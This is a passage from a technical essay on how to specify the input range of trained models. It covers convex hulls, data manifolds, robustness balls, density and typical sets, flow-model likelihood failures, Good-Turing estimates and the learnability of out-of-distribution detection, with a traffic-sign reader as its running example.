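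Nam and colleagues show that new combinations of the full set of inputs do no harm if each predicted quantity depends on only a few inputs, the training data cover the combinations of those few, and the network has learned the dependence correctly. A box is enough in that case. Moving through empty space roughly fits it, because the agent's next position depends on its present position and the command, not on where the block is. Contact adds dependencies between the agent and the block. To use this result, an engineer would need to know which inputs interact, and nobody can list those interactions for pixels.

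### Convex hulls

The convex hull excludes many of the unfamiliar combinations that the box allows. It is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull always lies within the box, and it can follow a slanted cloud of points.

It is much harder to write down. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, note that finding the faces of the hull is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time. Deciding whether a single input z is inside is easier. A computer looks for weights y₁ to y_N, none negative and together equal to 1, such that

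y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_N x_N = z

where x₁ to x_N are the training examples. If such weights exist, z is inside. The check needs the training examples themselves, or at least those at the corners, so the written description of the range is more or less the dataset.

The hull also contains images that no camera would take. For example, it contains weighted averages of a photograph of a 30 sign and a photograph of an 80 sign, which look like double exposures and have no right answer.

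A more serious problem is that nearly all genuine new images fall outside the hull. When there are more features than examples, as for a sign reader trained on 100,000 images, the hull is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and Barbiero and colleagues point out that a new point will almost never fall exactly on it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that having more examples than features helps very little. It uses a theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. If N is below about 2^(d/2)/d, the probability that a new point lies inside the hull of the first N goes to 0 as d grows. At d = 100 this threshold is about ten trillion examples.

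Balestriero and colleagues also measured real images, because photographs are not uniform samples from a ball. A trained network might arrange images more conveniently than raw pixels do, so they took the 512 internal features that ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, computes for each image. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these features at random and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images. The table gives the average percentage of test images inside the hull.

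| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 90 | 26 | 1 |

The ImageNet row is based on about a million training images of the same size as the sign reader's. An image inside the hull on all 512 features must also be inside it on any 30 of them, so the share inside on all 512 can hardly be higher than the figure in the last column. The researchers conclude that today's image models extrapolate almost all the time, if extrapolating means working outside the hull. They argue that because these models still perform well, being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises.

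### How far outside, and whether it matters

Earlier the same year, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull, and measured the distance from each image to the nearest point of the hull. The distances were moderate. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report that they range from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two training images. Images of random pixels lie much farther away. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, within the subject matter of the training set, from extrapolation to unrelated subject matter, such as giving an X-ray to a model for animal photographs.

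This suggests a looser precondition, that the input must lie within a certain distance of the hull. But pixel distance is a poor measure of unfamiliarity. The test images farthest from the hull were mostly very white or very black. Moving a cat across the picture or changing the background also produces a large pixel distance without changing the answer, and Yousefzadeh concedes that drawing an exact line is not easy. Distances between a network's internal features seem more meaningful, since images far from the hull by that measure look less like the training set. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that the two measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of images. Feature distances also change when the network does.

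In another experiment, Yousefzadeh and Mollick moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the hull and gave the result to a trained network. Accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, which suggests that the hull does not mark the region where the network is competent. The nearest point is a blend of training images (26 of them in one of Yousefzadeh's examples), and it usually looks so vague that a person would also struggle to recognise it. The test images were outside the hull largely because of the content that made them recognisable.

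An input can also fall outside the range because of features that don't affect the answer. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 examples and 1,000 independent features, 86.5% of new inputs fall outside the box, and therefore outside the hull. If the right answer depends on only one of those features, that feature is within its training range for 99.8% of new inputs. A model that has learned to use only that feature will be right on nearly all the inputs outside the box.

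In ordinary tables of data, where features are fewer, whether an example lies inside the hull is somewhat informative about error. Barbiero and colleagues trained three standard kinds of model on 109 public classification datasets, which had between 2 and 3,758 features. They scored each model separately on test examples inside and outside the hull, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. All three scored lower outside the hull. Logistic regression, the simplest, scored 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside, a support vector machine 0.85 and 0.76, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 0.88 and 0.82. The random forest did as well outside the hull as logistic regression did inside it, so the choice of model mattered about as much as staying within the range. They also observe that a point just outside the hull, close to known examples,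 may be easier to classify than a point inside it where examples are sparse.

### The manifold hypothesis

Since almost every possible array of pixels looks like static, photographs seem to occupy only a small and orderly part of the space. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data lie on or near a surface, usually curved, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A photograph of a given speed-limit sign depends mainly on the camera's distance and angle, the light, the weather and the wear on the sign. If 20 numbers describing such factors determined the picture, the images would form a 20-dimensional surface inside the 150,528-dimensional space.

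The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) is based on this idea. It presents methods from principal component analysis, which finds flat structure, to today's deep networks as ways of learning a low-dimensional distribution in a high-dimensional space, and applies the idea to images, body movements and text.

One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count neighbours. On a surface with k dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r^k, so doubling the distance multiplies the count by 2^k. Distances that Yousefzadeh reports for CIFAR-10 allow a rough estimate. Among its 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 pixel values, the average distance between two images is 4,838 and the smallest is 701. If the pixel values were independent and random, the average would be about 5,800, and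 the smallest distance among the 1.25 billion pairs would be about 5,400. The real distances vary far more, as they would if the images varied in only a few independent directions. If about half the pairs lie within the average distance, the count of pairs grows from 1 to about 625 million while the distance grows 6.9 times, which gives a k of about 10. This estimate is crude, and a single pair of near-duplicate photographs would lower it, but it suggests tens of dimensions rather than thousands.

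This does not conflict with the results on hulls. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, yet a new point on the circle never lies inside the polygon formed by the earlier ones. Balestriero and colleagues tested an artificial one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. They found that the number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve, and did not depend on the curve's own dimension. Yousefzadeh found test images outside the hull even on the 64 features of a network's last hidden layer. This rules out a flat low-dimensional arrangement with the test images inside the hull, but the images could still lie on a curved low-dimensional surface.

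A manifold is also an incomplete description of the training range. In the simulated block-pushing task, five numbers determine every image: two for the agent's position, two for the block's position and one for its angle. The images therefore form a surface of at most five dimensions, and the new tasks produce images on the same surface. But when the task changed from pushing the block to avoiding it, the planning success rate of one image-based world model fell from 85% to 27%, and another's fell from 74% to 11%. A third stayed at 85%, and the networks that received the true positions succeeded at least 99% of the time. The new images lay on the manifold, but in parts of it that the expert had rarely visited.

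An engineer who knew the manifold would still have to describe which part of it the data cover, perhaps with a box or a hull in the new coordinates. That would be much easier with five coordinates than with 150,528. But for real photographs, nobody has the coordinates. A network could learn to compute them, but it would also be a trained model whose input range is not written down.

### Small balls around the training points

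A proof about a neural network has to specify which inputs it covers. Cordeiro and colleagues write that in neural network verification, the data manifold means the inputs a network will encounter in operation. A specification should cover only the manifold, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. They add that in most cases the manifold has no precise mathematical definition. The most common substitute is a collection of small balls, one around each training input.

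Within each ball, the usual requirement is robustness, which means that a small change in the input should produce only a small change in the output. For a network f and a training input x̂,

for every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here ε is the radius of the ball, and δ is the largest output change the engineer will tolerate. For a classifier, the requirement is often that the top answer stays the same. A proof covers every image in the ball, and there are far too many to test individually. This is useful against adversarial inputs, whose alterations can be too small for a person to notice.

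Choosing a radius ε assumes that the right answer doesn't change within that distance of any training input. A single radius also treats all examples and directions alike, although changing a few pixels in a photograph of a distant sign may be enough to make a 30 read as an 80. If the radius is too large, the ball around a training input includes images with a different right answer, and the specification requires the component to get them wrong. A wrong training label also makes the specification require mistakes, whatever the radius.

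With a cautious radius, the balls leave out almost everything that the network will encounter. Cordeiro and colleagues print a sample specification for handwritten digits in which each pixel may change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Applied to CIFAR-10, this radius lets an image move at most about 141 from its centre, which happens when every pixel changes by the full amount. The closest two training images are 701 apart, so none of the 50,000 balls touch. Because the hull contains every training image, a test image is at least as far from its nearest training image as it is from the hull. The test images' distances from the hull range from about 136 to about 3,500, so the balls contain almost none of the test images, and possibly none.

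Even small, ordinary changes in a scene can move an image outside the ball. If the sign reader's camera moves slightly and the picture shifts by one pixel, values along the edge of the red ring may change by 100 steps or more. A dusting of snow has the same effect. A proof for all the balls would therefore cover no images from Norway in January and very few from Germany in July.

The description is also long. In VNN-LIB, the standard language for such specifications, the one-line robustness condition takes a couple of thousand lines for a single small image of a digit. Training sets contain from thousands to hundreds of millions of examples, and VNN-LIB cannot refer to a dataset. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let an engineer write "for each image in this file". That makes the specification readable, but a caller still needs the file to know what it covers.

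Chemists and map-makers use more generous rules, without proofs, based on distance from the training examples. For raw images, a generous radius quickly makes the specification contradictory. The radius would have to be at least 3,500 in straight-line distance to include the CIFAR-10 test images farthest from the hull. Two balls of that size overlap whenever their centres are less than 7,000 apart, and the average pair of training images is 4,838 apart. The balls around typical photographs of a cat and a lorry would then share many images, and the specification would require both labels for each.

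## Describing the range by probability: density, support and unseen cases

Boxes, hulls and balls mark where the training examples lie, while a description based on probability also includes how common each kind of input was. An engineer could use it to limit the sign reader to inputs that were reasonably likely in training. This would exclude the double exposures inside the convex hull, because cameras hardly ever produce them.

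### Support, level sets and typical sets

The support of the training distribution is often far too broad to serve as a precondition. Suppose the air temperature during the sign reader's drives follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 18 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. A Gaussian gives every interval a nonzero probability, so its support is the whole number line, including 500 °C. Images have the same problem. A camera sensor adds a little random noise to each pixel, and if that noise is Gaussian, every array of pixel values could occur, so the support includes television static.

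A tiny change in the probabilities can also change the support. If snow-covered signs had a probability of one in a trillion instead of zero, the support would include them.

A better description uses the density p(x), which is the probability per unit of length or volume near the input x. A density level set contains every input whose density is above some threshold λ, and engineers often choose λ so that the set contains 95% of the probability. For the temperatures, the 95% level set runs from 8.2 °C to 27.8 °C. When the data form separate clusters, the level set can split into separate pieces, whereas a box or hull also covers the gaps between the clusters.

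Infinitely many other regions also hold 95% of the probability, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. One contains every temperature except those between 17.7 °C and 18.3 °C. The level set is the smallest such region, which makes it a natural choice for temperatures, but in many dimensions it includes points that practically never occur.

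Coin tosses show how this happens. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and somebody tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there is only one sequence of 100 heads and about 1.4 × 10²⁸ with 60, so the number of heads is almost always near 60.

A standard Gaussian in d dimensions, whose coordinates are independent with average 0 and standard deviation 1, behaves the same way. Its density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre. But the amount of space at distance r grows as r^(d−1), and the product of the two is largest at r = √(d−1), which is therefore the most likely distance. With 100 dimensions, about 95% of points lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from the centre. Fewer than one in a trillion lie within 5 of the centre, although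 the density at the centre is about 5 × 10²¹ times the density at a distance of 10.

The typical set leaves such points out. It contains the inputs whose log density is close to the average log density of the distribution. For a batch of N inputs, the condition is

| H + (1/N)(log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_N)) | ≤ ε

where H is the entropy, which is the average of −log p(x), and ε is a tolerance. For one input from a high-dimensional Gaussian, the typical set is a thin shell around the centre. A level set accepts the centre, and the typical set rejects it.

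Both sets depend on how the data are encoded. Suppose the light intensity x at a pixel is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. Cameras usually store something close to the square root of the intensity, z = √x, and the density of z is 2z. A 95% level set for the stored values rejects the darkest 5%, while the density of x gives no reason to reject any value. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of encoding can make any distribution uniform, and then neither the level set nor the typical set distinguishes one input from another. A precondition of the form "p(x) is above λ" therefore also has to specify the encoding, and the data don't determine which encoding is right.

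### The cost of learning or testing a density

Developers have to estimate the density from n examples. The simplest method counts the examples within a distance h of a point. If h is small, few examples fall inside and the count is noisy. If h is large, the count averages over places where the density differs. For a density of smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives that stay bounded), the best weighted count has a squared error of order h^(2s) from averaging and of order 1/(n·h^d) from noise, since the volume of the neighbourhood shrinks as h^d. The best compromise between them gives a squared error of order

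n^(−2s/(2s+d))

No method does better in the worst case, by a standard result in statistics. Halving the error therefore multiplies the data needed by 2^((2s+d)/(2s)). The table gives this factor for s = 2.

| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as much |
| 10 | 11 times |
| 20 | 64 times |
| 100 | 67 million times |

For the sign reader's 150,528 dimensions, the factor has more than 11,000 digits.

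Testing whether data come from one particular distribution still takes many samples, even though it should be easier than learning an unknown distribution. For example, a test might need to distinguish a uniform distribution over all 2^d strings of d bits from a uniform distribution over a secret, randomly chosen half of them. The total variation distance between the two, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a string that appears for the first time looks the same under both, so only repeats can reveal the difference. Repeats are twice as common when half the strings are missing.

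With d = 20, there are about a million strings. Among 1,000 examples, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5 if all strings are in use and 1 if only half are, which is rarely enough to tell the two cases apart. Among 5,000 examples, the expected number is 12 or 24, which is usually enough. In general, the test needs on the order of 2^(d/2) examples. For a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white picture, that is about 10¹⁵.

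These are worst-case figures, and an engineer who can assume more about the data pays less:

- If the features are independent, the engineer can estimate d one-dimensional densities separately. The cost of testing for uniform bits then grows only as √d.
- If the density belongs to a known family, such as the Gaussians, there is only a fixed list of numbers to estimate. For 100 dimensions the list has 100 averages and 5,050 variances and covariances, and halving the squared error takes twice the data.
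- If the data lie on a surface with few dimensions, the dimension of the surface replaces d. The rough estimate of 10 for CIFAR-10 would mean 11 times the data, instead of 2⁷⁶⁹ times.
- If the density is extremely smooth, with s equal to half of d, halving the error takes four times the data in any number of dimensions.

Pixels are not independent, but there is good evidence for the low-dimensional assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes. As the number of pixels rose, the share of the space that each class of images occupied shrank exponentially. They call a distribution localised if a region with a volume of at most C·e^(−an), in n dimensions, holds all but a small fraction of its probability. Probability concentrated in so small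 a region must have a very high density there and almost none nearby, so methods that expect a smooth density over all pixel values are a poor fit.

### What learned densities do with unfamiliar images

Neural networks can estimate densities for images without anyone writing these assumptions down. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using a density model as a filter, which would refuse any input with a low density. Normalizing flows are well suited to this, because they compute a density exactly. A flow is a network that turns an image x into a list of numbers z by reversible steps, and training makes the results look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of the image follows from

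log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

where the last term accounts for how much the network stretches the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A filter that rejected low-density images would have kept the house numbers and rejected the CIFAR-10 images.

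A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, as did two other types of density model. Averaging five Glow models did not help. The error occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to how much the images vary. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre, as in the Gaussian example. For a restricted type of flow, an approximate calculation predicted the reversal regardless of the trained parameter values. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension, and moving any image's pixels towards grey raised its density. A density filter on the sign reader might therefore assign a higher density to a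 sign in thick fog than to one in clear weather.

Researchers disagree about whether the networks are at fault. On one view, unfamiliar images really can have a high density under the true distribution, and the remedy is to check for typicality instead. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, for instance, start from the observation that a model's typical set and its high-density region may not coincide. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity from earlier work that shows how a reversal can happen even with a perfect model. Let P be the training distribution, Q the source of the unfamiliar inputs and M the model. The average log density that M gives to inputs from P, minus the average it gives to inputs from Q, equals

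D(Q‖M) − D(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here D measures how badly M fits a distribution, and is 0 for a perfect fit. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, M fits P perfectly, and Q is a Gaussian with the same centre but half the standard deviation. The terms add up to 31.8 − 0 − 69.3 = −37.5, so the unfamiliar inputs from Q have a higher density on average than inputs from P.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the networks. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many draws. In that case the true density of house numbers is zero, and a perfect model would have infinite D(Q‖M) and separate the two sets completely. The learned models must then be wrong about house numbers. They also show that a model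 can fail in this way while producing good images and scoring well on held-out data.

Le Lan and Dinh reach the opposite conclusion, that even a perfect density is not enough, but they assume that the true density is above zero everywhere. The disagreement is therefore largely over whether the density of house numbers among CIFAR-10 images is exactly zero or just tiny, which no finite sample can settle. Zhang's account of the networks seems right either way, because the true density of house numbers among CIFAR-10 images can hardly be 2^3,300 times that of a typical animal. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* supports Zhang's account by showing that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in all photographs.

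Checking typicality under a learned model is also subject to estimation error. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) reports that, on artificial data, the typical sets of the learned and true distributions often overlapped little, even when the model could represent the true distribution. The paper proposes accepting only inputs that are typical under every model in an ensemble.

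Other repairs adjust the density score. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several of them on a model trained on clothing images. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a random clothing image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Unfamiliar images | Plain density | Likelihood ratio | Input complexity | Likelihood regret | Frequency method |
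|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 0.909 |
| Japanese characters | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 | 0.992 | 0.887 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Photographs of scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A likelihood ratio divides the density by the density under a second model of ordinary background. Input complexity corrects for how much a standard compression program can shrink the image. Both methods fix the failure on handwritten digits but do little better than guessing on images that the plain density handled almost perfectly. Likelihood regret, which re-fits part of the model to each new image and measures the improvement, scores above 0.96 throughout but requires a separate optimisation for every input.

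Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* defends the likelihood ratio as a principled method in its own right. The ratio gives the best possible test when the second model describes the unfamiliar inputs correctly. But to use it, the engineer has to describe the inputs outside the range as well as those inside it.

Work in 2026 has mostly moved away from a single density score. Kim and Yoon add random noise to each image before computing its density, with more noise for images that are less similar to a stored bank of training examples. A separate network, trained on a large general image collection, measures the similarity. This corrected the ordering on ten pairs of datasets. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, which suggests that the method relies mostly on similarity to the stored examples and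 that the flow merely measures how much noise was added. As a description of the range, the method is closer to the balls around training points than to a density.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) maps each input back to the noise from which a generative model would have produced it, and tests whether that noise fits a Gaussian. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses many intermediate values from its density model instead of only the final one, and tests whole batches of inputs. A batch test could reveal that a fleet of cars has started driving in Norway, but it cannot show that a single photograph is within the range. The reversal may be less of a concern for tabular data, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it is rare there.

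### Inputs that a trained gate wrongly accepts

In *Local Support Learning*, Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues (2026) analyse a weakness shared by checks trained on the data alone. They study language models that lose old skills when engineers train them further on a new task. To prevent this, they put a gate in front of each set of new adjustments. The gate applies the adjustments to a token (a word or piece of a word) only if the model's internal features for that token resemble the new task's data. It is a membership check, meaning that it decides during use whether an input belongs to the training distribution.

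The gate can make two kinds of error. It can reject part of the new data's support, called the deficit, or accept inputs outside the support, called the excess. Training reduces the deficit, because rejecting a training example raises the measured error. It does not reduce the excess, because a training objective that averages a loss over the current data gives zero weight to regions without any current data. Changing a trained gate to accept any extra region outside the support would leave the objective unchanged. Training did not constrain the constant c in the earlier toy network x + c·max(0, x − 1) for the same reason.

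Ben-Kish and colleagues give three examples in one dimension:

- Half the data are spread evenly between −3 and −2, and half between 2 and 3. A single Gaussian fitted to them has an average of 0 and a variance of 19/3. Any density threshold low enough to accept both groups also accepts everything between them, however many examples the engineer collects.
- The data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gate accepts inputs with an estimated density above 0.05. Two candidate densities both give 0.9 between 0 and 1. The first spreads its remaining probability thinly between 2 and 6, at a density of 0.025. The second concentrates it between 7 and 8, at a density of 0.1. The two fit every possible training set equally well, but only the second leads the gate to accept inputs between 7 and 8.
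- The data lie between 0 and 1 again, inputs can range from −10 to 10, and a classifier learns to separate the data from counterexamples between 2 and 3. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 does this perfectly. Each such gate also accepts everything from −10 to 0, ten times the length of the true range.

A good density estimate does limit the excess, provided that the true density is at least some value c everywhere inside the support. If the gate accepts inputs whose estimated density is at least τ, with τ between 0 and c, then

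volume of wrongly treated inputs ≤ (total density error) / min(τ, c − τ)

With c = 1 and τ = 0.5, a total error of 0.05 means the gate wrongly accepts or rejects a volume of at most 0.1. This still requires estimating the density, with the difficulties described above. The condition on c also excludes distributions that fade out gradually, such as that of the temperatures.

Their practical gate uses Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of Gaussians. They fit one mixture to the new task's data and a broader one to a small sample of general text, and the gate opens when the first gives the higher density. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the gate still opened on about 16% of tokens from other tasks, but the model kept 96.6% of its earlier performance on mathematics, coding and following instructions, compared with 76.6% without gates. Smoothing the decisions over neighbouring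 tokens, which usually belong to the same task, cut the wrong openings to 5% and raised the retained performance to 98.8%.

An error rate of 16% did little harm because each matrix of weights has its own gate, so one wrong decision affects only a small part of the computation. The sign reader would have a single check for the whole image, so the same rate would let through about one unsuitable image in six.

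Compared with the mixtures, a neural-network classifier was slightly better at recognising the new task but much worse at staying closed on other tasks, as expected from the third example. A gate made of balls around stored examples did about as well as the mixtures, but took 5.67 GB of memory instead of 13.8 MB, in a model whose weights take about 14 GB. The mixtures use less memory because they assume a shape for the data, which can be wrong, as in the first example. They also depend on the quality of the original language model's features.

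### The probability of an unseen kind

It is expensive to estimate where all the probability lies, but cheap to estimate how much of it the training data missed. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort the n examples into kinds, and let N₁ be the number of kinds that occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next example belongs to an unseen kind is

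N₁ / n

This works because removing an example from the dataset leaves no others of its kind only if that kind occurred once. N₁/n is therefore the share of examples that would have been of a new kind if they had arrived last.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. Suppose the sign reader has 100,000 training images, with these invented counts:

| Definition of a kind | Kinds seen once | Estimated probability of an unseen kind |
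|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0 | 0% |
| Speed limit, weather and light | 20 | 0.02% |
| Speed limit, weather, light and road | 6,000 | 6% |
| Exact pixel values | 100,000 | 100% |

The last row shows why the method needs labels that people find meaningful, because every photograph is new if the comparison is exact. With the second definition, about one image in 5,000 shows an unseen combination. If 10,000 cars each pass 200 signs a day, the fleet sees about 400 such images a day.

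Unlike the accuracy of density estimation, the accuracy of this estimate does not depend on the number of dimensions. The estimate is usually wrong by no more than about 1/√n, however many kinds exist, and by much less when few kinds occur exactly once. For 100,000 images, 1/√n is 0.3 percentage points.

The method assumes that the examples are independent and that future inputs come from the same distribution. Video breaks the first assumption. If a car films a rare sign for a second, the sign may appear in 30 frames, so no kind of sign occurs only once. Counting each pass of a sign as one example fixes this. If the examples come from German summers, selling the car in Norway breaks the second assumption, and the estimate does not apply to how often Norwegian drivers will meet snow.

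A low estimate also doesn't mean that the model reads the familiar kinds correctly. The estimate covers only recorded properties. If the labels leave out the sun's position, it stays at 0.02% no matter how often low sun washes out the digits.

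## What can be proved about recognising inputs from outside

The Good-Turing estimate covers new kinds of input from the same source as the training data. A caller also needs to know when inputs come from a different source. Theorists have worked out when an algorithm can guarantee detection, which depends on the assumptions it can make and on whether it receives a sample of the new inputs as well as the training data. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of the new inputs.

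### Training data alone

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an algorithm receives n labelled examples from the training distribution P. In use, each input comes from P with probability 1 − α and from another distribution, Q, with probability α. The algorithm must label inputs from P correctly and flag inputs from Q as unfamiliar, without having examples from Q or knowing α. Detection is learnable if, as n grows, some algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error that the available rules allow, at a single rate that holds for every pair of P and Q under consideration.

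Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable with any useful set of rules if every pair of P and Q is allowed. Overlap between P and Q is enough to cause this. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, so numbers between 0.5 and 1 can come from either. If 10% of inputs come from Q (α = 10%), accepting those numbers causes errors on 5% of all inputs, and flagging them causes errors on 45%. If α is 90%, the two figures swap. The training examples look the same in both cases, so a detector cannot learn from them which choice is better. July photographs from Austria create this problem for the sign reader.

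Fang and colleagues prove that considering only pairs with disjoint supports, which share no inputs, is still not enough if the available rules have a finite VC dimension, can flag any single input and include one that accepts infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a set of yes/no rules is by the largest number of points to which the rules can give every combination of answers. Intervals on a line, which answer yes inside and no outside, have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval answers yes, no, yes to three points in a row. Half-spaces, which answer yes if a weighted sum of d features exceeds a threshold, have a VC dimension of d + 1.

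When all inputs come from P, a finite VC dimension guarantees that enough examples will produce a good rule. There is no such guarantee for detecting inputs from outside P, because the examples all come from P. Fang and colleagues also considered an easier goal, a score that ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, and found similar impossibility results.

Their theorem has an exception when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images. Detection is then learnable for disjoint supports if the rules include almost every possible way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. This is little help to the sign reader, because a detector that can draw any boundary has to learn about each input separately, and there are far too many possible images for that.

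Detection can also be learnable when P is one of a finite list of distributions, provided that for each P on the list, one rule is close to the best possible both on P and on every Q that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

### Conditions that make detection possible

The definition above requires a single rate for all pairs of P and Q, which may be too strict. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size, set by the desired error and confidence, is enough for every pair. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always stops with a good detector, but nobody can bound the number of examples in advance.

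For example, suppose P is uniform over an unknown list of whole numbers and Q produces whole numbers that are not on the list. An algorithm can draw examples until new numbers become rare, which it can check with the Good-Turing estimate, and then accept exactly the numbers it has received. This works for every list, but a longer list needs more examples, and no single sample size is enough for all lists. Detection is therefore non-uniformly but not uniformly learnable.

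Disjoint supports alone do not allow even non-uniform learning because, as Garov and Chaudhuri explain, infinitely many pairs of P and Q fit any finite sample. For instance, P might be uniform over all numbers between 0 and 1, while Q produces only numbers above 2. Or P might be uniform over a secret list of a trillion numbers between 0 and 1, while Q always produces the same number, which is in that range but not on the list. An algorithm that draws 1,000 examples from P will almost certainly receive 1,000 different numbers in either case, so it cannot tell the cases apart.

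If P covers the whole range, the algorithm has to accept numbers it has never received, or it will flag almost everything. But an algorithm that does this will probably also accept Q's number when P is a list. Drawing more examples does not help, because however many the algorithm draws before it stops, a long enough list would look the same as the whole range.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no algorithm can keep its average error below α(1 − α) for every pair P and Q with disjoint supports, where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, and a system that accepts everything has an error of 10%. The proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough if some available rule separates P from Q perfectly. Each rule in the counterexample accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and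 the set of rules has a VC dimension of only 1.

When detection is possible, the basic method is to accept an input only if no Q that is compatible with the examples could have produced it. The details depend on what the algorithm can assume:

- **Supports a fixed distance apart.** Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from the support of P. No unfamiliar input can then lie within τ of a training example, so the detector can accept everything in a ball of radius τ around each example.
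- **Smooth densities.** Suppose the supports are disjoint and Q has a density f that satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ. Since f is 0 at every training example, it must be small nearby, and small balls around the examples are safe. In one dimension with C = γ = 1, a ball of radius r contains at most r² of Q's probability, so 1,000 balls of radius 0.003 contain at most 0.9%. If P has the smooth density instead, that density fades to 0 at the edge of its support, and the detector can accept the regions where it is clearly above 0.
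- **Convex support.** If the support of P has no dents, it contains the convex hull of the training examples, so the detector can accept the hull. This fails if P puts nearly all its probability on the edge of a disc, because the hull of any finite sample misses nearly all of the edge. It works if P has a density, since the edge then has zero probability.

The table shows what each assumption allows. "Bounded" means that the support of P has a diameter below a known limit.

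| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | If also bounded |
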